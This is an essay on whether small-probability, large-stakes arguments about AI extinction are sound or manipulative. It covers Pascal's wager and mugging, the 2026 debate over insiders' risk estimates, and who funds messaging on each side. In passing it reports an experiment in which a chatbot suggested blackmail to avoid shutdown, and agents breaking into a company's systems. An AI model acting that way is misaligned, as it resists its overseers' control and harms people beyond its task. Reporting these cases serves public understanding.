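# Small-probability, large-stakes arguments about AI risk and the charge of manipulation

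## What is a small-probability, large-stakes argument, and where does it appear in talk about AI?

A small-probability, large-stakes argument is an argument for acting against an unlikely disaster because it would be immense if it happened. Such arguments are old in theology and common in public safety, and people have applied them to artificial intelligence for about two decades. Some researchers fear that AI will surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task, becoming what they call a superintelligence, that its aims may conflict with ours, and that humanity would then lose control of its future or die out. Many other people think this is improbable. Those trying to warn them often grant the point for the sake of argument and say that the stakes justify action anyway. Some critics call these appeals manipulative. The people who make them reply that they are ordinary prudence, or that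 the probability isn't small.

In this debate, probability means degree of belief, because there are no known cases of civilisations building superhuman machines from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent is reporting how confident they are that it will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two well-informed people may give different figures. The disaster is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. To decide whether an unlikely disaster is worth guarding against, people use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

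Households do this when they buy fire insurance. Suppose a $300,000 home has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $100 a year. An insurer has to cover its own costs, so it might charge $150, and the family loses money on average by buying the policy. Most people would still think the family foolish to go without it, because the harm a loss does to a family isn't proportional to its size in dollars. The policy has positive expected value if losing the house is more than 3,000 times as bad for the family as losing $150, which it easily is for a family with no other savings. The family is therefore sensible to insure against a fire that nobody in the house expects.

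Extinction differs from a house fire in that no policy pays out afterwards. All that anyone can buy is a lower chance of the event, as one buys a smoke alarm or better wiring. The argument then runs:

1. The catastrophe would be an immense loss.
2. The chance that it will happen is greater than zero.
3. A certain action would lower that chance.
4. The action costs little in comparison with the loss.
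5. Therefore people ought to take the action.

Put this loosely, the conclusion does not follow. An action can cost little beside the loss of everything and still cost more than it is worth, if it hardly changes the odds. Expected-value reasoning requires something stricter than premise 4, namely that

Δp × L > c,

where L is the size of the loss, c the cost of the action and Δp the amount by which the action lowers the chance of the loss. Let L be the deaths of 8 billion people. A programme that lowers the chance by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and one that lowers it by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life, though the catastrophe is the same in both cases. Anyone who wants the argument to succeed at one in a trillion has to make L larger, and the usual way is to count all the people who might live in the future if humanity survived, a number with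 no obvious ceiling.

Δp is the marginal probability, the amount by which a particular action changes the chance of the catastrophe. The baseline probability is the chance of the catastrophe without that action. For AI, people often call it p(doom).

### The wager and the mugging

Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, gave the argument its most famous form in notes published after his death as the *Pensées* (1670). He addresses a reader who cannot tell by reason whether God exists. Pascal compares the question to a coin toss that the reader has to call, because to go on living as before is already to bet against God. If he bets on God, he stands to gain an eternity of happiness and to lose a few worldly pleasures. When the reader worries that he may be staking too much, Pascal answers that a man would be a fool to refuse a bet of one life to win three at even odds, and that an infinity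 of happy life would justify the stake at far worse odds. The reader has no answer to this but still cannot believe, so Pascal advises him to start by behaving as believers do, with holy water and masses, and to let belief follow.

Pascal's wager depends on the infinite prize. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the size of the probability does not matter. Most philosophers have not been convinced. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (Leben 2020) lists the standard objections, two of which are relevant to AI. One is that it is unclear what an infinite gain would mean. The other is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish people for worshipping the wrong one.

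Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who is now one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, argued that the problem arises even when the stakes are finite. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, a 2007 blog post, he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our (simulated) world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, that many levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on the theories of probability that Yudkowsky had in mind, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest description gets longer, and a number this large takes only a few symbols to write down. The threatened death toll therefore grows far faster than the probability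 shrinks, so paying has the higher expected value.

Yudkowsky posed the mugging as a puzzle about how to design an AI. A person would dismiss the stranger, but an AI that strictly followed such a rule might let tiny differences between absurd possibilities determine everything it did. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution and invited philosophers to find one. Only later did critics apply the mugging to people who warn about AI.

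The version that most philosophers know is Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to return ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines and, when asked, puts the chance that the mugger would keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal makes the good reply that the bigger the promise, the less he believes it, and that he doubts the mugger has that much money.

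The mugger has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and measures utility in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this and adds that he sets no upper limit on utility. The mugger now claims magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will use them as promised. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers a hundred times that, which makes the expected gain nearly 100 happy days. Pascal believes the mugger hardly more than he did at the start, but he hands over the wallet because he can see no flaw in the mathematics.

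Both of these muggers rely on magic, and a reader may feel that the magic makes the stories silly. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) removes it. In a present-day pub, a stranger tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint by appealing to research on existential risk. He argues that humanity's future may be enormous and that everyday actions have some infinitesimal chance of affecting it. This argument is much closer to what people say about AI.

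### How large does the chance have to be?

In public arguments about AI, people conflate three claims: that any chance of catastrophe above zero is enough to require action, that a chance of a few per cent is enough, and that catastrophe is likely. These claims need different evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

Pascal himself claimed that any chance is enough when the stakes are infinite, and Leben has applied this claim to AI most explicitly. He starts with a 2008 lawsuit in which the German chemist Otto Rössler tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider at CERN because it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists dismissed the chance as extremely small, but Leben writes that none of them declared it utterly impossible. If any chance of infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, the collider should have stayed off. To avoid that result, Leben counts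 a risk only if it is plausible. In his judgement, the black hole may fail this test while AI could pass it. The argument against AI is then that a plausible risk of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, that the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, and that the risk of it is plausible. Leben puts no figure on the threshold for plausibility, and a risk that crosses it counts the same whether its probability is 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

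Leben finds each of these premises credible but still concludes in favour of building AI. He argues that humanity might also die out because it lacked a superintelligence to save it from some other threat. If that is plausible too, both building AI and not building it risk an infinite loss. He holds that the two losses cancel, leaving only the finite benefits, which favour AI. The cancelling is doubtful, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value, and one would at least want to know which catastrophe is more probable. His argument repeats the objection from many gods, in which the stakes are infinite and the size of the chances is ignored, so a second story with an equally bad ending is enough to undermine an argument based on the first.

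People who think a few per cent is enough still care about the size of the chance. In Nanda (2022), *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda advised recruiters in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He suggested that they drop the moral philosophy about distant generations and simply argue that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. Nanda notes that people expect bridges and planes to have failure rates far below 0.1 per cent. He also says that the 1 per cent claim is weird and that newcomers are right to doubt it when they first hear it.

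The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell offers a similar argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), but he uses 1 per cent for a different probability, the chance that within a decade people will develop a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. The chance of extinction would be lower, depending on how likely humanity is to survive the technology. Chappell concludes only that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, which he does not specify. One reader replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 per cent, and that even at 1 per cent the available safety research would not reduce the danger. These are the right kinds of objection to raise, whether or not they are correct. The first concerns the baseline probability and the second the marginal probability, and evidence could in principle settle either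 against Chappell. The first objection would be irrelevant against someone who holds that any chance at all is enough.

Sensible people act on chances well below a few per cent. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million, and objects only to reasoning in which the stakes are so vast that the probability hardly matters. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar distinction on psychological grounds. It argues that people can learn to think about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves when the chance is around 1 in a billion.

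*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that catastrophe is likely if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. It leaves open the possibility that nobody will. The same view appears in an exchange on the newsletter of Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. A reader asked where the double-digit estimates came from, and the reply was that the problem is too complicated for an exact calculation, but that the situation as a whole points to extinction as "the default outcome" if superintelligence comes soon. People who believe this don't need a small-probability argument, just as someone who thinks a bridge will probably fall doesn't need one to justify closing it. Their dispute with doubters is about whether the belief is true.

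Listeners confuse these views partly because one speaker can hold more than one of them. Nanda argues from a 1 per cent chance, though his own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent. He is asking listeners to grant only as much as the conclusion requires, which is not underhand. But a listener who hears "even 1 per cent would be enough" may mistake it for Pascal's claim that any chance would do, or for an admission that the speaker thinks the chance is tiny.

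The possible faults discussed so far are faults of reasoning, such as an infinite quantity that makes no sense, a probability without support or an action that would not help. The charge of manipulation concerns how a speaker treats an audience. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but roughly they mean influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Bostrom's mugger has found out what principles Pascal is committed to, teases him for being so sure that he can tell a liar from an honest man, brings up a crowd of sweet little orphans, and has to leave for another appointment just as Pascal begins to have doubts. None of this changes the calculation, and a reader could object to all of it even if the calculation were right. Yudkowsky, by contrast, published a calculation and told his readers that he thought it must be wrong somewhere,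 and nobody would say that he had manipulated them. Whether the argument is sound therefore does not settle whether the people who use it are manipulating their audience.

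## Who calls these appeals manipulative, and what do they allege?

People who object to warnings about AI usually call them ghost stories, fear marketing or hype rather than manipulation. By June 2023, the idea that AI could cause human extinction had become a mainstream talking point. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app, said it had spread because "ghost stories are contagious" and people find it exciting to be afraid (quoted in OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk*, 2023). Two months later, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender (2023) called for regulation based on research into real harms rather than on "glorified press releases about existential risks". Three years after that, a resignation brought the dispute to a much larger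 audience.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training language models there and at OpenAI. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his thread on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people in the industry sounded calmer in the press than in private.

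The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make an AI's aims match what people want. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that current models are not an extinction threat and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, also backed Coxon, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views.

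On the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about its dangers.

By 21 September, the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) had attributed a stronger claim to an Anthropic whistleblower, that there was a more than 10 per cent chance everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup. This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, but neither man had made the combined forecast in the posts that started the argument.

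In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published by the magazine *Prospect* on 7 October, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that so few journalists had asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know such a thing. He thinks disputing the figure is a mistake because the problem is "the framing". On this view, a sceptic who argues Hubinger down from 10 per cent to 1 has already conceded too much. In his account, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and treating technical progress as a law of nature. Ball writes that the public has "been groomed for years to respond in this way", which comes close to an outright charge of manipulation. But he also suspects that the industry's leaders now believe the myth themselves, so he isn't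 accusing them of simple lying.

Ball's essay contains several complaints at once, and other critics add more. They come to five:

1. Speakers offer enormous stakes and a number in place of evidence, so that doubts about the evidence never get a hearing.
2. Speakers frighten people in order to stop them thinking.
3. AI companies advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous.
4. AI companies want rules that would shut out their rivals.
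5. Somebody pays for the message, and the audience does not know who.

A warning can be open to one of these complaints but not the others. For example, an unpaid amateur can terrify people, and a company can use a calm, well-documented report to advertise itself.

### Numbers in place of evidence

Jones (2026) makes the charge most bluntly, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Jones writes that Coxon gave little detail about how AI might wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would. Hubinger's forecast depends on AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and Jones says there is no evidence of those either. Journalists then repeated the round numbers without asking where they came from.

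Neither Coxon nor Hubinger was strictly making a small-probability argument, since Hubinger's figure is more than ten times the one Nanda thought sufficient. The critics doubt that the figure is a finding at all. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk completely unquantifiable and says adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, from the political news site Talking Points Memo, compares the habit to venture capital, where investors back ten start-ups with nearly absurd plans because one of them might make a fortune. Unlike people estimating AI risk, however, investors can count how many of their earlier bets paid off.

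Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google and co-founded the company Adaption, recalls in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. She says that fear now seems quaint, and asks why the discussion centres on a single future event instead of on evidence. One false alarm is weak evidence that later warnings are false, particularly when the later systems are so much more capable, but it is a fair reason to ask insiders for evidence to support their warnings.

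Jones overstates when he says there was no evidence at all. Coxon cited the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is good evidence that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do, but it doesn't show that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, or any other figure.

Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", meaning how reporters decide whose judgement counts. Ball had argued three weeks earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), that people who work in AI have mostly predicted wrongly and that a job in the industry makes a commentator less reliable. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, argues more narrowly that most insiders who expect extinction know very little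 about the fields in which they imagine it starting, a point Talking Points Memo endorses. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how a pandemic spreads. The objection is weaker when the question is whether engineers can control the systems they build. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, for example, is about his own job.

The critics document that well-placed people announced figures without deriving them and that at least one interviewer didn't press the matter. They only infer that anyone used the stakes to silence doubt. Derbyshire's reply to Hinton shows how the prospect of a terrible outcome can make an interviewer forget to ask the obvious next question, but it doesn't show that Hinton wanted that. The complaint would better fit a speaker who answered every request for evidence by saying that even a tiny chance of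 extinction is too much.

### Fear

Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct, and predicted that generalities would only make the public more anxious and lead to bad policy (Fortune, 2026). Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for *Puck News*, agreed that Coxon had disclosed nothing about his former employers that was not already public. Many left-leaning critics went further and said the AI people were "just trying to scare us". Talking Points Memo, which reports this response, grants that it may be true but finds it too convenient for people who already distrust the industry.

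The best evidence that some advocates appeal to emotion is their own account of their methods. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where makers of online videos learned how to talk about AI catastrophe. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on the subject, told them about a video that had flopped. The video covered an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He has since moved towards stories about AI takeovers because, he said, stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

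Another speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, used to work at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He said he had learned to avoid technical terms and tell strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." He said they swear and ask him to explain. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has paid for videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

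These examples show people choosing words for their emotional force, as journalists and charities also do, and an accurate video can have a frightening title. It would take more evidence to show that the fear is meant to prevent thought, and Ladish's story is some evidence against it, since his listeners respond by asking questions. Some advocates also worry about the method. In *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, a Manifund proposal seeking money to advise video makers, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA lists "fear mongering & paralysis" among the risks of its own project. It says that frightening messages often need to come with something the audience can do, and it plans to test which framings work best. Public health campaigns run such tests too, though a suspicious reader could see them as preparation for manipulation.

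### Advertising, and rules against rivals

Some critics allege that warnings of AI catastrophe work as advertising because they suggest that a machine powerful enough to end the world is worth buying. Jones calls the technique "criti-hype", by which he means exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. Asked in an El Español interview, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), whether the apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, Bender says yes. In her view, people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem both describe an all-powerful technology that is inevitable and nearly here, a description meant to convince customers that they should buy it soon.

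Critics can point to a financial motive. When Hubinger posted his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took the post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. The timing is suggestive but proves little, because Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all previously given figures of 10 per cent or more. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, is more careful than Bender. She told The Irish Times that warnings might be, at least in part, a marketing strategy for some people. She also urged the public to be wary of companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk", a criticism that would apply even if every executive were sincere.

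The companies clearly gain from looking powerful, but the claim that they issue the warnings for that purpose is a guess. Several writers think it is a bad guess. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, doubts that a product sells better because it might kill its buyers, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction. Big Technology agrees that the warnings are poor marketing for the companies but notes that people who quit and speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

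The complaint about rivals concerns appeals to legislators. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry or firm bends regulation in its own favour. A company could use fear of extinction to obtain rules so expensive to follow that small competitors, and those who give their models away for anyone to use and modify, could not comply. The blogger at fromjason.xyz accuses Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, of helping such a strategy along. The blogger's evidence is that Green promoted Yudkowsky's book and then made an argument resembling what Altman and other chief executives have told Congress. However, people can make similar arguments because they hold similar beliefs, and Green does not even believe that AI would kill us. He told the reporters of the Philadelphia Inquirer story that he leans towards thinking the idea silly.

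In Washington the accusation falls mainly on Anthropic. Super PACs, the American political funds that can spend without limit, call the AI safety community "doomers" and say it promotes regulation that would favour the company. The Inquirer describes these funds as backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump, who would benefit from lighter rules. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI and has since started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that he had earlier declared that the doomers' narratives "were wrong", which is a claim about their forecasts, not their motives.

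The financial connections behind the accusation are real. Anthropic took early investment from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, and both men are among the most influential donors to the AI safety movement. So some of the people who have funded the warnings have also invested in a company that presents itself as the safe choice. But the claim that they fund the warnings to help the company is again only an inference. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the AI companies. He worries that many of them are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, the connection softens the advocates' proposals, which is different from what Sacks alleges.

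Anthropic says that every AI company needs more scrutiny, itself included. Both a sincere company and a self-interested one large enough to afford the lawyers would say this. To tell which Anthropic is, one would have to check whether particular rules it has supported cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk supported him. Hooker objected that a few large companies were proposing to set the pace for everyone else, and that a company cannot say things must stop while it alone is responsible enough to continue. This complaint does not depend on the companies having a hidden plan. Other critics claim more than their evidence supports. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) says that Bill Gates's proposed limits on AI would give Silicon Valley the powers of government.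 But in the passage it quotes, Gates wants elected officials, teachers, health workers and other members of the public, rather than AI companies, to decide.

### Who pays for the message?

Groups that warn about AI do pay people to spread the warning. The sums are public, as is the reason, which is to reach more people. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Green's programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. In its public call for applicants, *Digital Media Accelerator*, it says it wants creators who already have a following and will make AI risk a regular subject. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, from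 Moskovitz's foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), invites applications for books, podcasts and YouTube videos.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has also taken part. In 2022 it judged a competition, announced in *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, that offered $20,000 in prizes for public writing and videos. It later worked with a campaign organiser whose post *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* mentions running creator campaigns with the Center and other groups. One of these campaigns reached more than 2.5 million views through five creators. The organiser later helped found the Frame Fellowship, which held the gathering in Berkeley. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output during the eight-week programme to AI's effects on society, which included automation at work as well as catastrophe.

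Marcus has said that the doomers are "fabulous at getting truly massive funding", which he put at perhaps a billion dollars. Even if that figure is right, it shows only that the movement is rich, while the complaint is that the funding is concealed. A public call for applicants doesn't settle whether it is concealed either, because someone watching a video has no reason to read the funder's website, so the label has to be on the video. The Inquirer describes ControlAI's collaborations as paid or sponsored and names no creator who hid the fact. A fellowship is harder to judge, because it supports a person for two months and no single video need look like an advertisement.

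There is better evidence of concealment on the other side. Build American AI is a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours the AI industry. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a *WIRED* investigation, which reported that the nonprofit paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. Some of the posts were labelled as advertising but didn't make clear who had paid. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* adds that marketing agencies then offered $5,000 for a TikTok video about China. The suggested script had the speaker say that if China overtook the United States in AI, it might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. This too appeals to fear of an uncertain disaster, but it was written by people who want AI to go faster. *WIRED*'s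 sources were an employee of one of the agencies and creators who had received the offer. OpenAI said it had given no money or support to the nonprofit or the super PAC.

Lorenz, who had criticised Coxon for spreading fear, has also investigated his opponents. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston connect Leading the Future to several accounts that posed as independent and mocked its critics. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It later began quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who had started posting about AI on the same day.

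The largest campaign alleged so far is also the least certain. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by a watchdog called the Midas Project, concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably taking money to promote articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts carried no disclosure, but one had an advertising label and named Build American AI. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) treats the payments as alleged.

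## How does the argument differ from ordinary expected-value reasoning?

Small-probability arguments about AI apply the same rule that governments, insurers and engineers use, which is that the expected benefit of an action must exceed its cost. Any difference from ordinary practice must therefore come from the numbers people put into the rule.

Suppose a government programme would cost $1 billion and lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. American government agencies generally value the prevention of one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the programme would be well worth its cost by their standards. A charity might still save more lives by spending the money elsewhere. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which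 pays for bed nets, prevented a child's death for every $3,710 it received. If that price held, $1 billion would save about 270,000 children.

Suppose the government's advisers now report that they were too optimistic, and that the programme would lower the risk by only one in a billion. It would save 8 lives in expectation, at $125 million each, and the agencies would turn it down. A thousandfold error in the marginal probability reverses the decision, so the government has good reason to find out which figure is right.

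Future people change the calculation. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would be a loss greater than 10^16 human lives (10 million billion), even if nobody ever settled space or ran minds as software. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the conclusion Bostrom drew, that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. With Bostrom's figure in the rule, the same programme looks like this:

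| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 8 | $125 million |
| 10^16 | 1 in a million | 10 billion | 10 cents |
| 10^16 | 1 in a billion | 10 million | $100 |

Once the calculation includes 10^16 lives, the advisers' correction raises the cost of saving a life from ten cents to $100, which is still far cheaper than bed nets. If the government is willing to pay $10 million to save a life, it should fund the programme as long as it reduces the risk by at least one in 100 trillion. Nobody can measure the effect of a research programme or a treaty anywhere near that accurately.

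The argument differs from ordinary expected-value reasoning when no plausible change in the evidence about the probability could alter its conclusion. One can test for this by taking the lowest probability an informed sceptic might defend and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The decision to buy fire insurance, by contrast, depends on the evidence. A family paying $150 to insure its house would stop if it learned that the chance of the house burning down in a year was 1 in 30 million rather than 1 in 3,000, because the expected loss would be only one cent.

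A programme meant to reduce the danger might increase it, for example by helping companies build powerful machines sooner. Multiplying by 10^16 lives magnifies a harmful effect as much as a helpful one. However large the stakes, someone who relies on the size of the future therefore needs good reason to think that the programme helps more than it harms, and cannot simply assume that trying does no harm.

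The figure of 10^16 is also disputable. Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk have inflated the value of reducing it, and he begins with cumulative risk, the danger humanity faces over its whole future. Surviving this century saves all those future lives only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. If each of those centuries carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity can expect about 99 more. With a billion people in each, some 10^11 future lives are at stake, a hundred thousand times fewer than Bostrom's figure. The programme would then cost about $10,000 a life if it lowered the risk by one in a million, and nearly $10 million a life if it lowered it by one in a billion. At the higher price, the agencies would hesitate, and the advisers' correction would matter again.

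### Chances near one in a million

Small chances are not themselves the problem. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, gives examples from safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Even so, airlines fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost always land safely, but nobody thinks the careful pilot is a victim of Pascal's mugging. Lewis says the same of civil engineers, since perhaps one structure in a million collapses in a year. He also says it of the astronomers who look for asteroids on a collision course with Earth, although the chance of a planet-killing impact is at most about one in a million per century.

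Lewis addresses people who worry that they have fallen for Pascal's wager by working on a risk they put at only 1 in 1,000. He argues that a chance ten times smaller makes the work ten times less valuable, other things being equal, but doesn't make the calculation illegitimate. He suggests one in a million as a cautious limit above which nobody should invoke Pascal's mugging, and he allows that people may need different rules for a probability of 10^-60.

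In his examples, evidence could change the conclusion. A plane crash kills a few hundred people, so if engines became a thousand times more reliable, airlines could sensibly drop some of their precautions, and regulators could say which ones.

The comparison with AI is also weaker because airlines have records of millions of flights, while people estimating the risk from AI have none. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested that this matters more than the size of the chance. If good astronomical data showed that a telescope had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, the reader would accept the calculation, but a figure that is more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that such figures should be discounted, but he would still act on the discounted number. That seems the better policy, since some estimates are more reliable than others, and sorting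 them only into sound and unsound would throw away what little people know.

A warning about AI resembles Pascal's mugging when the speaker uses the size of the stakes to make up for having no case that the danger is real, or that the proposed action would reduce it. Thinking disaster unlikely doesn't by itself make a warning Pascalian, and most people who work on AI safety put the chance far above one in a million.

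### How the mugger wins

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal loses his wallet partly because of the order in which the two men speak. Pascal first names a probability, p, that the mugger will deliver, and the mugger then names a reward, N. By Pascal's own principles, he should hand over the wallet if p × N exceeds its value, c. The mugger only has to name a reward larger than c/p, which he can always do if p is above zero and Pascal sets no limit on value.

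Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal's money even though Pascal still believes the mugger is almost certainly lying. He does this by promising a larger reward, which takes no effort. An ordinary swindler has to make his victim believe him. To sell a bridge he doesn't own, he must forge a deed or hire an accomplice, and a suspicious buyer can check the deed. The mugger could return the next day for Pascal's watch, and if a second mugger promised a still larger reward for it, Pascal would give it to him instead.

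The mugging bears on manipulation because anyone who names a large enough number can control a person who maximises expected value and sets no limit on value, whether or not the number is true. Asking for evidence, the usual protection against liars, no longer works because the victim agrees to act without being convinced. An honest person who believes that 10^16 future lives are at stake may get a donation from him as easily as a fraud could.

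Bostrom's estimate of the future population still differs from the mugger's offer because it is fixed, and other people can check its assumptions, as Thorstad has done. The mugger chooses his reward after hearing how sceptical Pascal is. An advocate for AI safety would begin to resemble the mugger if he answered each new doubt about the probability with a larger estimate of the stakes.

### The devil's tickets

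Giving up expected value would not end Pascal's difficulties, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a person on her deathbed who receives a ticket from God, good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. He keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1 per cent.

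| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

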